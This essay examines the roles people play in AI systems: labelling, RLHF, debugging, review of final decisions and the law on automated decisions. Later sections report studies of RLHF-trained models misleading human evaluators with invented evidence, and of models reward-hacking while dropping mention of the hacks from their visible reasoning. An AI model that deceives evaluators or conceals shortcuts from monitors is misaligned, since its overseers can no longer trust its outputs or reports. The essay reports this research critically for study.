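# Why people are kept in AI systems: training, debugging, final decisions and joint performance

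## Where people enter an AI system and what each reason asks of them

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in the work of an automated system. The phrase is older than present-day AI. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces it to supervisory control, the branch of engineering that studies operators who programme and watch largely automatic processes. It then spread to the design of computer interfaces and later to machine learning. It now covers a worker who labels photographs, a doctor who signs a report and an officer who approves a strike. These people are present for different reasons, and someone who serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

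### From the first label to the complaint

An AI that looks for tumours in medical scans depends on people long before it is used on patients. Someone chooses the disease and the training scans. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, then mark the tumours in old images so that the model has correct answers to learn from. Rahwan counts this labelling as a simple form of human in the loop. Because expert time is expensive, developers can have an algorithm pick out the images it is least certain about and send only those to the radiologists. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* calls this method active learning.

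People are also needed to find faults once a system is in use. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, look after 17 of its own scan-processing algorithms. Each algorithm starts with a limited release, in which the team checks that the right scans reach it and volunteer radiologists try it in their ordinary work. After that, it can fail in two ways. In a technical failure, it produces nothing, for example because the computer runs out of memory, and software detects this and emails the IT staff. In an algorithmic failure, the program finishes but gives an unhelpful result, such as an outline around the wrong region. This triggers no alert because the program ran normally, so someone who knows the anatomy has to notice the error and report it. For three of the algorithms, the hospital also keeps the outlines its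 specialists have corrected, to find the cause of the errors and to build a labelled dataset for later models.

For the patient, what matters is the *final decision*, the choice that takes effect after the AI has given its output. It may match the AI's answer, the doctor's first impression, or neither. With four of the Mayo algorithms, a radiologist opens the result in a viewer and accepts it, sends it for rework or rejects it. With another four, imaging specialists correct the AI's outlines before a clinician sees them. Staff also review the output of the remaining nine, but the hospital does not formally record what they do with it, so there is no count of how often they agree with the AI.

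The radiologist does not always keep this role. Blake (2026) reports in a trade-press article, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, that the company Vara obtained a European certification in September 2026 that lets its software file breast-screening reports on normal exams without a radiologist directly reviewing them. If so, people still built the software and can still monitor its record, but nobody has to look at each normal scan.

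Monitoring an AI system is a separate job. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's accuracy can fall even when nobody changes the model, because the patients, the scanners or the way doctors code a disease can change. Mayo staff therefore check their algorithms daily, weekly and yearly. One week, the number of scans reaching an algorithm for tracing nerve fibres fell to zero. The algorithm still worked, but the routing software didn't recognise the scans' new description. The staff also end up monitoring users. When they looked into an odd spike in use, they found that a new user who wanted kidney-stone measurements had been clicking on body-composition results by mistake.

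Last, a patient may believe that the AI missed something. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of how hospitals should govern AI, recommends that patients and staff have an accessible way to report problems and that serious incidents be reported to manufacturers and authorities. It also recommends recording the software version, the relevant output and the clinician's reading of it, so that somebody else can reconstruct the case. European law also provides a "right to obtain human intervention" in a decision made by an automated system, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. The person who intervenes reviews one case after the event. She needs different information than the radiologist who first read the scan did, and usually more of it.

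People are present at every stage of an AI system, even when its maker sells it as autonomous. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for focusing mostly on the person closest to each decision and overlooking the designers, buyers and inspectors who had more influence over it.

### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

A *human in the loop* is a person whose input or approval the system needs to complete its task, such as a radiologist who must sign each report before it leaves the hospital. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. The radiologist would be on the loop if the software filed its own reports and she could stop or recall them. Those reports would go out even if she did nothing, whereas a report that needs her signature would not.

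The terms for human involvement are most precise where the stakes are highest. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, applied "human-in-the-loop" to weapons that can select targets and use force only on a human command. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites this definition in an argument about American military AI. An on-the-loop weapon selects and strikes targets under the oversight of an operator who can override it. Human Rights Watch also warned, in a point that applies well beyond weapons, that supervision can be so limited that a system is in effect out of the loop, even when someone is formally assigned to supervise it.

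Crootof and colleagues use "in the loop" more loosely, for anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. This includes many people whom others would describe as "on the loop", and it deliberately does not require that the person be effective. They also show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the task. Lifts no longer have operators, so no human is in the loop if the task is to move between floors, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, no human is in the loop when an AI marks a shadow on an image, but a radiologist may be in the loop when the task is deciding on a biopsy.

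*Human oversight* means that a person monitors a system in use, and corrects or stops it where necessary. It covers work both in and on the loop, but not labelling, which happens before the system is in use. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, requires at least one operator to actively monitor the system's operation, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. A later EDPS checklist (2026) calls for stricter oversight where the risk is higher, with formal and fail-safe procedures where a system threatens people's rights and lighter ones elsewhere.

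### Better than the doctor, or better than both

If a person is there to improve the result, one has to ask what the result is better than. *Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, write this out for yes-or-no decisions. Let X be the truth (tumour or no tumour), H the doctor's own judgement, A the AI's output and F the final decision. Augmentation is then

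Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X),

and synergy adds the further condition

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Suppose that, out of 100 scans, a radiologist working alone reads 80 correctly and an AI working alone reads 90 correctly. Both are right on 72 scans, only the AI on 18, only the radiologist on 8, and neither on 2. Two hospitals use this same AI and have equally skilled radiologists, who see the AI's answer before making the final decision. When the radiologist and the AI agree, their answer stands. The hospitals differ only in how well their radiologists settle the disagreements.

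| Who is right at first | Scans | Final decision right, hospital A | Final decision right, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Only the AI | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Only the radiologist | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 93 |

Hospital A has augmentation without synergy, because its score of 85 beats the radiologist's 80 but falls short of the AI's 90. Hospital B has both. The difference comes from the *overrides*, the cases in which the radiologist rejects the AI's output and decides otherwise. In hospital A she overrides the AI nine times and is right twice, so the score is 90 + 2 − 7 = 85. In hospital B she overrides it five times and is right four times, so the score is 90 + 4 − 1 = 93. For any yes-or-no decision, the person must be right in more than half of her overrides for the joint score to beat the AI's. This condition does not depend directly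 on her accuracy when she works alone.

In a hypothetical hospital C, the radiologist never overrides the AI. Together they score 90, ten points higher than she would alone, so the result counts as augmentation even though she contributed nothing. When the AI is better than the doctor, the doctor can achieve augmentation just by copying its answers.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, grant that most people who praise human-AI teams have synergy in mind, since otherwise one would just use the better of the two. But augmentation, they note, can be the useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If a doctor has to decide anyway, the sensible comparison is between the doctor with the AI and the doctor without it. The choice of measure therefore depends on first deciding whether a person must stay in the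 system, which cannot be determined from accuracy figures.

Both measures are also crude in that they count a missed tumour and a false alarm as equal errors, but an oncologist would weigh them differently.

### The reasons, and how to tell whether they are met

Rahwan gives the human in an AI system two functions besides helping it to learn. One is to spot and correct misbehaviour. His example is a credit-scoring system that turns down an adult because someone mistyped the applicant's age; a human who sees the applicant's photograph may notice the error. The other is to be accountable, bearing the consequences if the system does harm. One person need not perform both functions. The accountable party can be an operator in a tight loop, such as a drone pilot, or programmers in a slow one, such as those who spend years on a self-driving car. The two functions are still related, because Rahwan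 expects the person who bears the consequences to have an incentive to prevent mistakes. That person can act on the incentive only if she can see the mistakes coming.

With those functions in view, it is easier to say what would count as success for each of the main reasons to involve people.

People who *build* the system succeed if the model improves. Their labels are good if a model trained on them does well on scans it was not trained on, and their debugging is good if faults are found and stay fixed. They do not need to be with the patient to do this work. If another source supplied equally good labels, this reason for involving people would disappear.

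When the *law* requires a person, the test is whether the legal duty has been met. DLA Piper, a law firm, describes human oversight as a central requirement for high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Suppose a statute requires a doctor to review every report, and the radiologist in hospital C reads each scan, has the power to overrule the AI and never finds a reason to. She fails the performance test, because the AI alone would have scored the same 90, but she may well have met the legal duty. It is less clear whether a colleague who signs without looking has met it. The EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. This is a working definition, and the EDPS says it is not a legal interpretation, but if a court adopted it, the legal test would move closer to the performance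 test.

The *ethical* reason concerns the patient's standing and who can be blamed. It requires somebody who can give her reasons for the decision and who had enough power, information, judgement and time to answer for it fairly. Crootof and colleagues treat those four as the conditions under which one might legitimately hold the human responsible. Some people go further and hold that a machine's verdict on a weighty matter reduces a person to her data, however accurate the verdict is.

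*Joint performance* is the only reason measured by a score. If the AI could legally and ethically work alone, the score is synergy, which is how much better the person and the AI perform together than the better of the two does alone. If it couldn't, the score is augmentation, which is how much better they perform together than the person does alone.

There are other reasons besides these four. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, including slowing a system down and preserving someone's job. They stress that a regulator may want a person there even if it makes the system somewhat less accurate. They also argue that nobody can judge whether the person is succeeding until someone has named the role.

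At Hospital A, the tests for keeping a person in the system give different answers. The AI alone makes ten errors per hundred scans, but with the radiologist involved there are fifteen, so on performance alone she should be removed. A legal duty may keep her there, and an ethicist may prefer fifteen errors for which a doctor is accountable to ten for which nobody is. Someone can hold that view, but they should do so knowing that it means five more errors in every hundred scans.

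The burden of keeping people in an AI system, and whether doing so brings any benefit, depend on four disputed questions. The first is whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues found that on average they do not, though the results varied considerably. The second is whether reviewers catch the AI's errors or fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The third is whether requiring a person's signature assigns responsibility where it belongs or merely to whoever was nearest. The fourth is whether AI can take over its own training and debugging, where the case for keeping people has so far seemed strongest.

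## The case for people in training and debugging

The need for people in building an AI system looks like the hardest reason to dispute for keeping them involved. Whether a summary is helpful or a letter to a bereaved customer is tactless depends on what people want, and no instrument measures that. A model has to learn it from text people wrote, answers they corrected or choices they made. Finding mistakes requires people for a related reason. A model that has learned the wrong lesson can still score well, because its scores may come from the same training that taught it the lesson. Someone who knows what the model was for has to notice that it isn't doing what was intended.

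Training on a vast amount of human writing doesn't reliably make a large language model do what a user asks. The model begins by learning to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, responded with three more story assignments, as though the request came from a teacher's worksheet. Those assignments might plausibly come next on a web page, but the user wanted a story. After people trained the same model further, it wrote one.

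### From labels to preferences

The simplest thing a person can contribute is a label, such as "tumour" for a scan. Active learning saves an expert's time by sending her only the doubtful cases. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 old scans and a radiologist has time to label 500. The model trains on her first 100 labels, then estimates the probability of a tumour in each remaining scan. If three scans get 0.98, 0.53 and 0.03, the model is uncertain only about the second, so the software sends her that one. She labels the 100 most doubtful scans, the developers retrain the model, and the software draws up a new list. This method can miss errors the model makes with confidence. If the scan at 0.03 does show a tumour, the radiologist never sees it and the error goes uncorrected. To catch such errors, developers also have to give her some scans chosen at random.

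Labels suit tasks with a short list of possible answers. For open-ended tasks, such as explaining a contract in plain English, a person can instead write a *demonstration*, a complete example of a good response that the model learns to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, and trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Demonstrations are slow to write, and they don't show the model what makes another answer worse.

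People can usually compare two answers faster than they can write one, so the contractors then ranked the model's answers, four to nine of them for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Records of which output a judge preferred are called *preference data*.

Nobody could rank every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what the judges would say. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the scores translate into a prediction as follows:

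P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a judge will prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

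The reward model starts with poor guesses and improves by comparing them with the judges' actual choices. Its error on each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the judge's choice. If the judge prefers A, to which the model gave 73%, the error is about 0.31. If she prefers B, to which it gave only 27%, the error is about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average error, and the unexpected choice changes the gap between the two scores nearly three times as much as the expected one.

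In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 further prompts for which no contractor wrote or ranked anything. The reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer y, the main quantity that training tries to raise is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this step. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model can find answers that the reward model rates highly and people would not. The reward model knows people's taste only from the sort of answers they ranked, and its scores become less trustworthy as the language model moves away from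 those.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the model it produced was InstructGPT. When both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3, so the work of forty people had done more for the model's usefulness than a hundredfold increase in its size. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The procedure took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

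InstructGPT was trained on the judgments of only forty contractors. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and two of them would agree on a comparison about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and answered their questions about hard cases, and the company's customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to this particular group, but they also checked whether the result held beyond it. Other contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the people they had learned from. These results are reassuring about contractors in general but less so about everyone else, since the new contractors came from the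 same suppliers.

A predicted 73% chance that a judge prefers A can also mean either that every judge finds the choice close or that about a quarter of them firmly prefer B. Most of the OpenAI comparisons had a single judge, which is too few to distinguish the two cases. The difference hardly matters for a recipe, but it does for a text about a minority, where Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to judges who belong to the group. Developers who train on human judgments therefore have reason to choose the judges carefully and to ask more than one about each comparison.

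### From contractors to specialists

As models improved, developers needed judges who knew more. A contractor who can rank two summaries may not know which of two treatment plans would harm the patient. Developers still use ordinary preferences as well. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the company's public description of a 2025 model, lists human preference data among the model's training materials, along with a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.

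Experts now also write *rubrics*, lists of criteria with points attached. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest such efforts, in which 262 doctors, at OpenAI's request, wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about sudden chest pain. A doctor might give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 5 for naming other warning signs, and −8 for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. An answer that tells the person to call an ambulance but also recommends a dose earns 2 points out of a possible 15. A lay judge might have liked that answer, because a precise dose sounds expert.

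HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of score can also serve as a reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on questions in medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A specialist can write a rubric and have an AI model apply it to any number of answers, so an hour of her time goes much further than if she ranked the answers herself. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, language models also wrote the rubrics, guided by reference answers. How far such AI feedback can replace human feedback is disputed.

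Specialists also supply the tasks used to test AI. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their real work into assignments for AI. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human's without knowing which was which. Someone who has never drafted a legal brief or planned a production line would struggle to write such an assignment, let alone grade the result.

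This development narrows the claim that people are indispensable. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a mathematical proof follows the rules, so nobody has to label each attempt. People are still needed to decide what the tests should cover, and the chest-pain answer had no test until a doctor wrote one.

### When the judges are fooled

The main objection to human feedback is that it rewards whatever people approve of, and people approve of some wrong answers. If a persuasive wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one, and is easier to produce, training will favour persuasion. More human feedback would then make the model harder to supervise.

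In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They trained small language models, of about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks, with rewards meant to resemble human approval. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a short program. For the reading task, they tried a reward model built for this kind of question and then a general one built from users' votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because students they had watched checking code wrote only two or three simple tests.

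They then recruited 35 readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and 10 students with programming experience. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each one. Readers had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

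| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specially built reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed, while the evaluators' approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the evaluators'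 own tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had caught deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in earlier research, but this one did little better than guessing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later undermined much of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They went through the code and found that the reading model had seldom seen enough of the story to answer. The software cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), when the average story had about 5,000. They estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward model saw no story at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the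 full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they re-ran only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder defect whose effect nobody has measured. Wen and colleagues responded that the missing text was part of the design, since real judges often lack the time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but it narrows the finding to a claim that human feedback teaches models to mislead when the judges cannot check the answer and the models cannot find it either. The critics accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products that learned from their users' reactions. They question how strong the effect is when developers give both the model and its judge what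 they need.

The original experiment gives another reason to keep human judges. Wen and colleagues knew which answers were wrong only because other people had worked out the right ones without a time limit. Three to five readers had settled the answer to each reading question, and programmers had written an average of 34 tests for each coding problem. When the researchers used these slower judgments as the reward, the model's answers became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The objection to human judges therefore applies much more strongly to hurried judges than to careful ones. It is strong again for problems so hard that no one could tell a good answer from a bad one even with unlimited time, because there would be no slower judgment to use as the reward.

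### Finding and fixing faults

The second half of the case is about debugging a model after it has learned something it shouldn't have. Unlike in ordinary software, there may be no faulty line to find. The program can run exactly as intended and still produce bad answers because of what the model learned. People can still work in a regular order, in which they collect failures, group them, trace each group to a cause, fix the cause and test again.

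InstructGPT shows each step on a small scale. Contractors recorded failures by marking whether an answer ignored the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. The researchers then noticed patterns. For example, the model accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said that some experts believe the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The model also hedged, saying that nobody could accurately predict what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed.

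Grouping matters because failures that look equally silly can have different causes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the sock answer came from the data, because few training prompts had contained a false premise. They suspected that the pumpkin answer came from the objective, because their instructions had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so the contractors preferred cautious answers and the reward model learned to favor them. Only someone who knew what was in those instructions could have made that connection. For both faults, they proposed having people write prompts designed to make the model fail and adding the results to the training data.

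For a third fault, the team went on to try repairs and test them. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, lowered the reward considerably and did not fully restore some of the lost ability. Mixing some of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. If the team had tested only whether users liked the answers, it would have missed both the fault and the difference between the remedies.

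When an AI system has several components, it can be hard to tell which one caused a mistake. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a program that captioned photographs in three stages. One component listed the objects it detected, a second composed candidate sentences from the list, and a third picked the best sentence. A bad caption could start with any of them, and a later component could hide or magnify an earlier mistake. To simulate a repair, workers corrected one component's output by hand, such as the list of objects, and the remaining components ran on the corrected version. Other workers then judged the new captions. If correcting the list greatly improved the captions, the object detector was worth fixing. Engineers can use this method to estimate how much a repair would improve the captions before they build it. They can also find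 cases where repairing one component does little good because the next can't use the better input.

Chandna and colleagues found the shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment through the same sort of investigation, and their case is unusually well documented. They had meant to build on the experiment, not refute it, and their first run reproduced its results. Then they noticed that their models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of answers, and this happened in run after run. The model that Wen and colleagues had released from the stage before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time, so reinforcement learning alone could not be the cause. They then found the limit on story length in the code. To test whether it mattered, they gave another AI model the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the short one still contained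 the answer. Finally, they fixed the problem and ran the training again.

Chandna and colleagues finished with the step that debuggers most often skip. The repaired version differed from the original in several ways, so they cut the text again and kept the other changes. Accuracy dropped to little better than chance, which confirms that the missing text had stopped the model from learning. But the misleading pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return, so the newer language model or the new answer format must have helped remove it. Elsewhere they blame the pattern entirely on the missing text, which is more than this check supports. A further run could have separated these two causes, but each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a university's budget.

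### Can users do the debugging?

The people in these examples were researchers with access to the code and the training data. Most people who work with an AI system have neither, though they often see its mistakes first. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that let ordinary users correct such mistakes. The program sorted messages by topic, such as hockey or baseball, and showed the user which words had led to each choice and how much each word counted. If it had put too much weight on a word, the user could change the weight directly and watch the sorting change. Compared with people who could only relabel messages, these users understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. A modern language model is far more complex than this word-counting program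 and has no short list of weights for a user to adjust.

Even if users cannot repair a system, practice at finding its faults might teach them when to trust it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants first judged each review alone, then decided again after seeing the AI's verdict, with the ten words that had most influenced it highlighted. They were not told that the AI was right on eight out of ten reviews. Between two rounds of ten reviews, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on eight more. They corrected the highlighted words, said whether the AI was right, and learned what they had missed. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

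Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% in the groups that did the exercise, while always copying the AI would have scored 80%. Participants also became less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong at first, doing so 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. The fall was steepest, from 43% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's worst failures first. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. The choice of examples may have made this worse, because the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the real ones.

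The exercise also may not have caused the decline. The researchers found no significant difference when they compared the changes across all four groups, including the one that had done no debugging. It is safer to conclude that this kind of practice gives no visible benefit. Unlike corrections to the message sorter, which improved its next decisions, corrections to the hotel-review system did not change the system and could only change the user's opinion of it. Debugging improves a system when the findings reach somebody who can repair it.

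### When training reaches the reasoning

A recent analysis by Google shows how training can damage the evidence that people need for debugging. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. One thing they look for is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that recognizes a test and returns the expected output. But if training meant to discourage these shortcuts also influences what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn either to take fewer of them or to stop mentioning them.

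To estimate the effect of such pressure, Google re-examined an earlier, small training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have mistaken this for a great improvement. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

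In a similar Google run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was hidden from the training process. This supports Google's diagnosis that direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the drop in the first run. That first run was small and was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

These figures give developers a reason to penalize only what the model does, not its reasoning. This rule is slightly uncomfortable because it lets a model state a bad intention without being punished for the statement. But a developer who punishes the statement loses the easiest way to discover the intention. The rule also protects only one source of evidence, the model's reasoning. Google could count the silent hacks because it examined the solutions too, and somebody had to decide in advance what a hack looks like in a finished solution.

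AI agents now do some of this auditing, but an audit finds only what someone has thought to look for. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model that was exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This ability affects how far developers can rely on reading that reasoning, but nobody knew about it when the model came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

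## The case from law for a person who decides or reviews

Debugging a system helps the people it assesses later, but does little for someone it has already rejected. Suppose a warehouse company uses software to rank 200 job applicants, and one of them comes 180th because the software treated her two years of caring for her father as unemployment. If engineers find and fix the fault a month later, she has still lost the job.

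If hiring software ranks an applicant lower because of a two-year gap in her work history, lawmakers who insist on a person in such decisions want her to have a hearing, so that she can explain the gap. They also want her to get reasons, because otherwise she would never learn that the gap counted against her. Somebody must be able to correct the ranking, and somebody must answer for it if it was unlawful. She may get some of these protections without the others. Software could send her an accurate list of reasons with nobody there to hear her reply, or a clerk could listen to her without having the power to change the result.

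Legislators have tried three approaches. They limit the decisions that software may make alone, require companies to build systems that people can oversee, and give people who are rejected the right to have a human review the decision. The approach affects how companies behave. If a law covers only decisions that software makes alone, for example, a company can avoid it by employing someone who does just enough for the decision to count as partly human.

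### Limits on what software may decide alone

France's 1978 data protection law already barred companies and public bodies from judging a person's conduct solely on an automated profile. In the EU today, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Rejection by recruiting software is one such decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

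These safeguards cover only decisions that software makes alone. If a recruiter at the warehouse company considers the application and then rejects it, the applicant can't use Article 22 to contest the result, though she keeps the GDPR's general rights to see and correct her data. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on what a recruiter has to do to count as taking part in the decision.

European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person routinely apply the software's result without influencing it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2023 to Uber, which had cut drivers off from its app for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases.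 The court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained the reviewers' qualifications.

It is harder to say who decides when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

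The Court wanted to close a gap that could leave applicants without an explanation of their scores. A lender can't explain a score it did not calculate, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to if it had decided nothing. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time, so an employee's signature at the lender would have made little difference. One odd consequence of the ruling is that SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use the score. The same score can be a decision when one bank follows it and only information when another weighs it against payslips and savings. The Court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow the score before it "draws strongly" on it. A vendor that ranks job applicants for employers faces the same uncertainty.

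### What a person must do to count

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026 it replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, its version of the regulation, turning a general restriction into a permission with conditions. The new rules cover significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", which Article 22A defines. Article 22B restricts these decisions when they use sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires the organization to tell people about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The warehouse company may now leave ordinary rejections in Britain to software, as long as it provides the Article 22C safeguards.

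*Meaningful human involvement* is the legal standard a person's part in a decision must meet to count as more than a formality. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, explains how it reads the phrase in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. She must do this for every person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The organization should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

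Human involvement can do little for the person affected, as one of the ICO's examples shows. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, though the example doesn't mention the manager asking the employee why he was late. Because a human took the decision, he can't use Article 22C to make representations. Employment law may give him a hearing, but a manager who reads the data properly can meet the data protection test without speaking to him.

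California's new regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, don't apply if a human reviewer meets three conditions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals). The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the case, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The software then does not "substantially replace" human decision-making.

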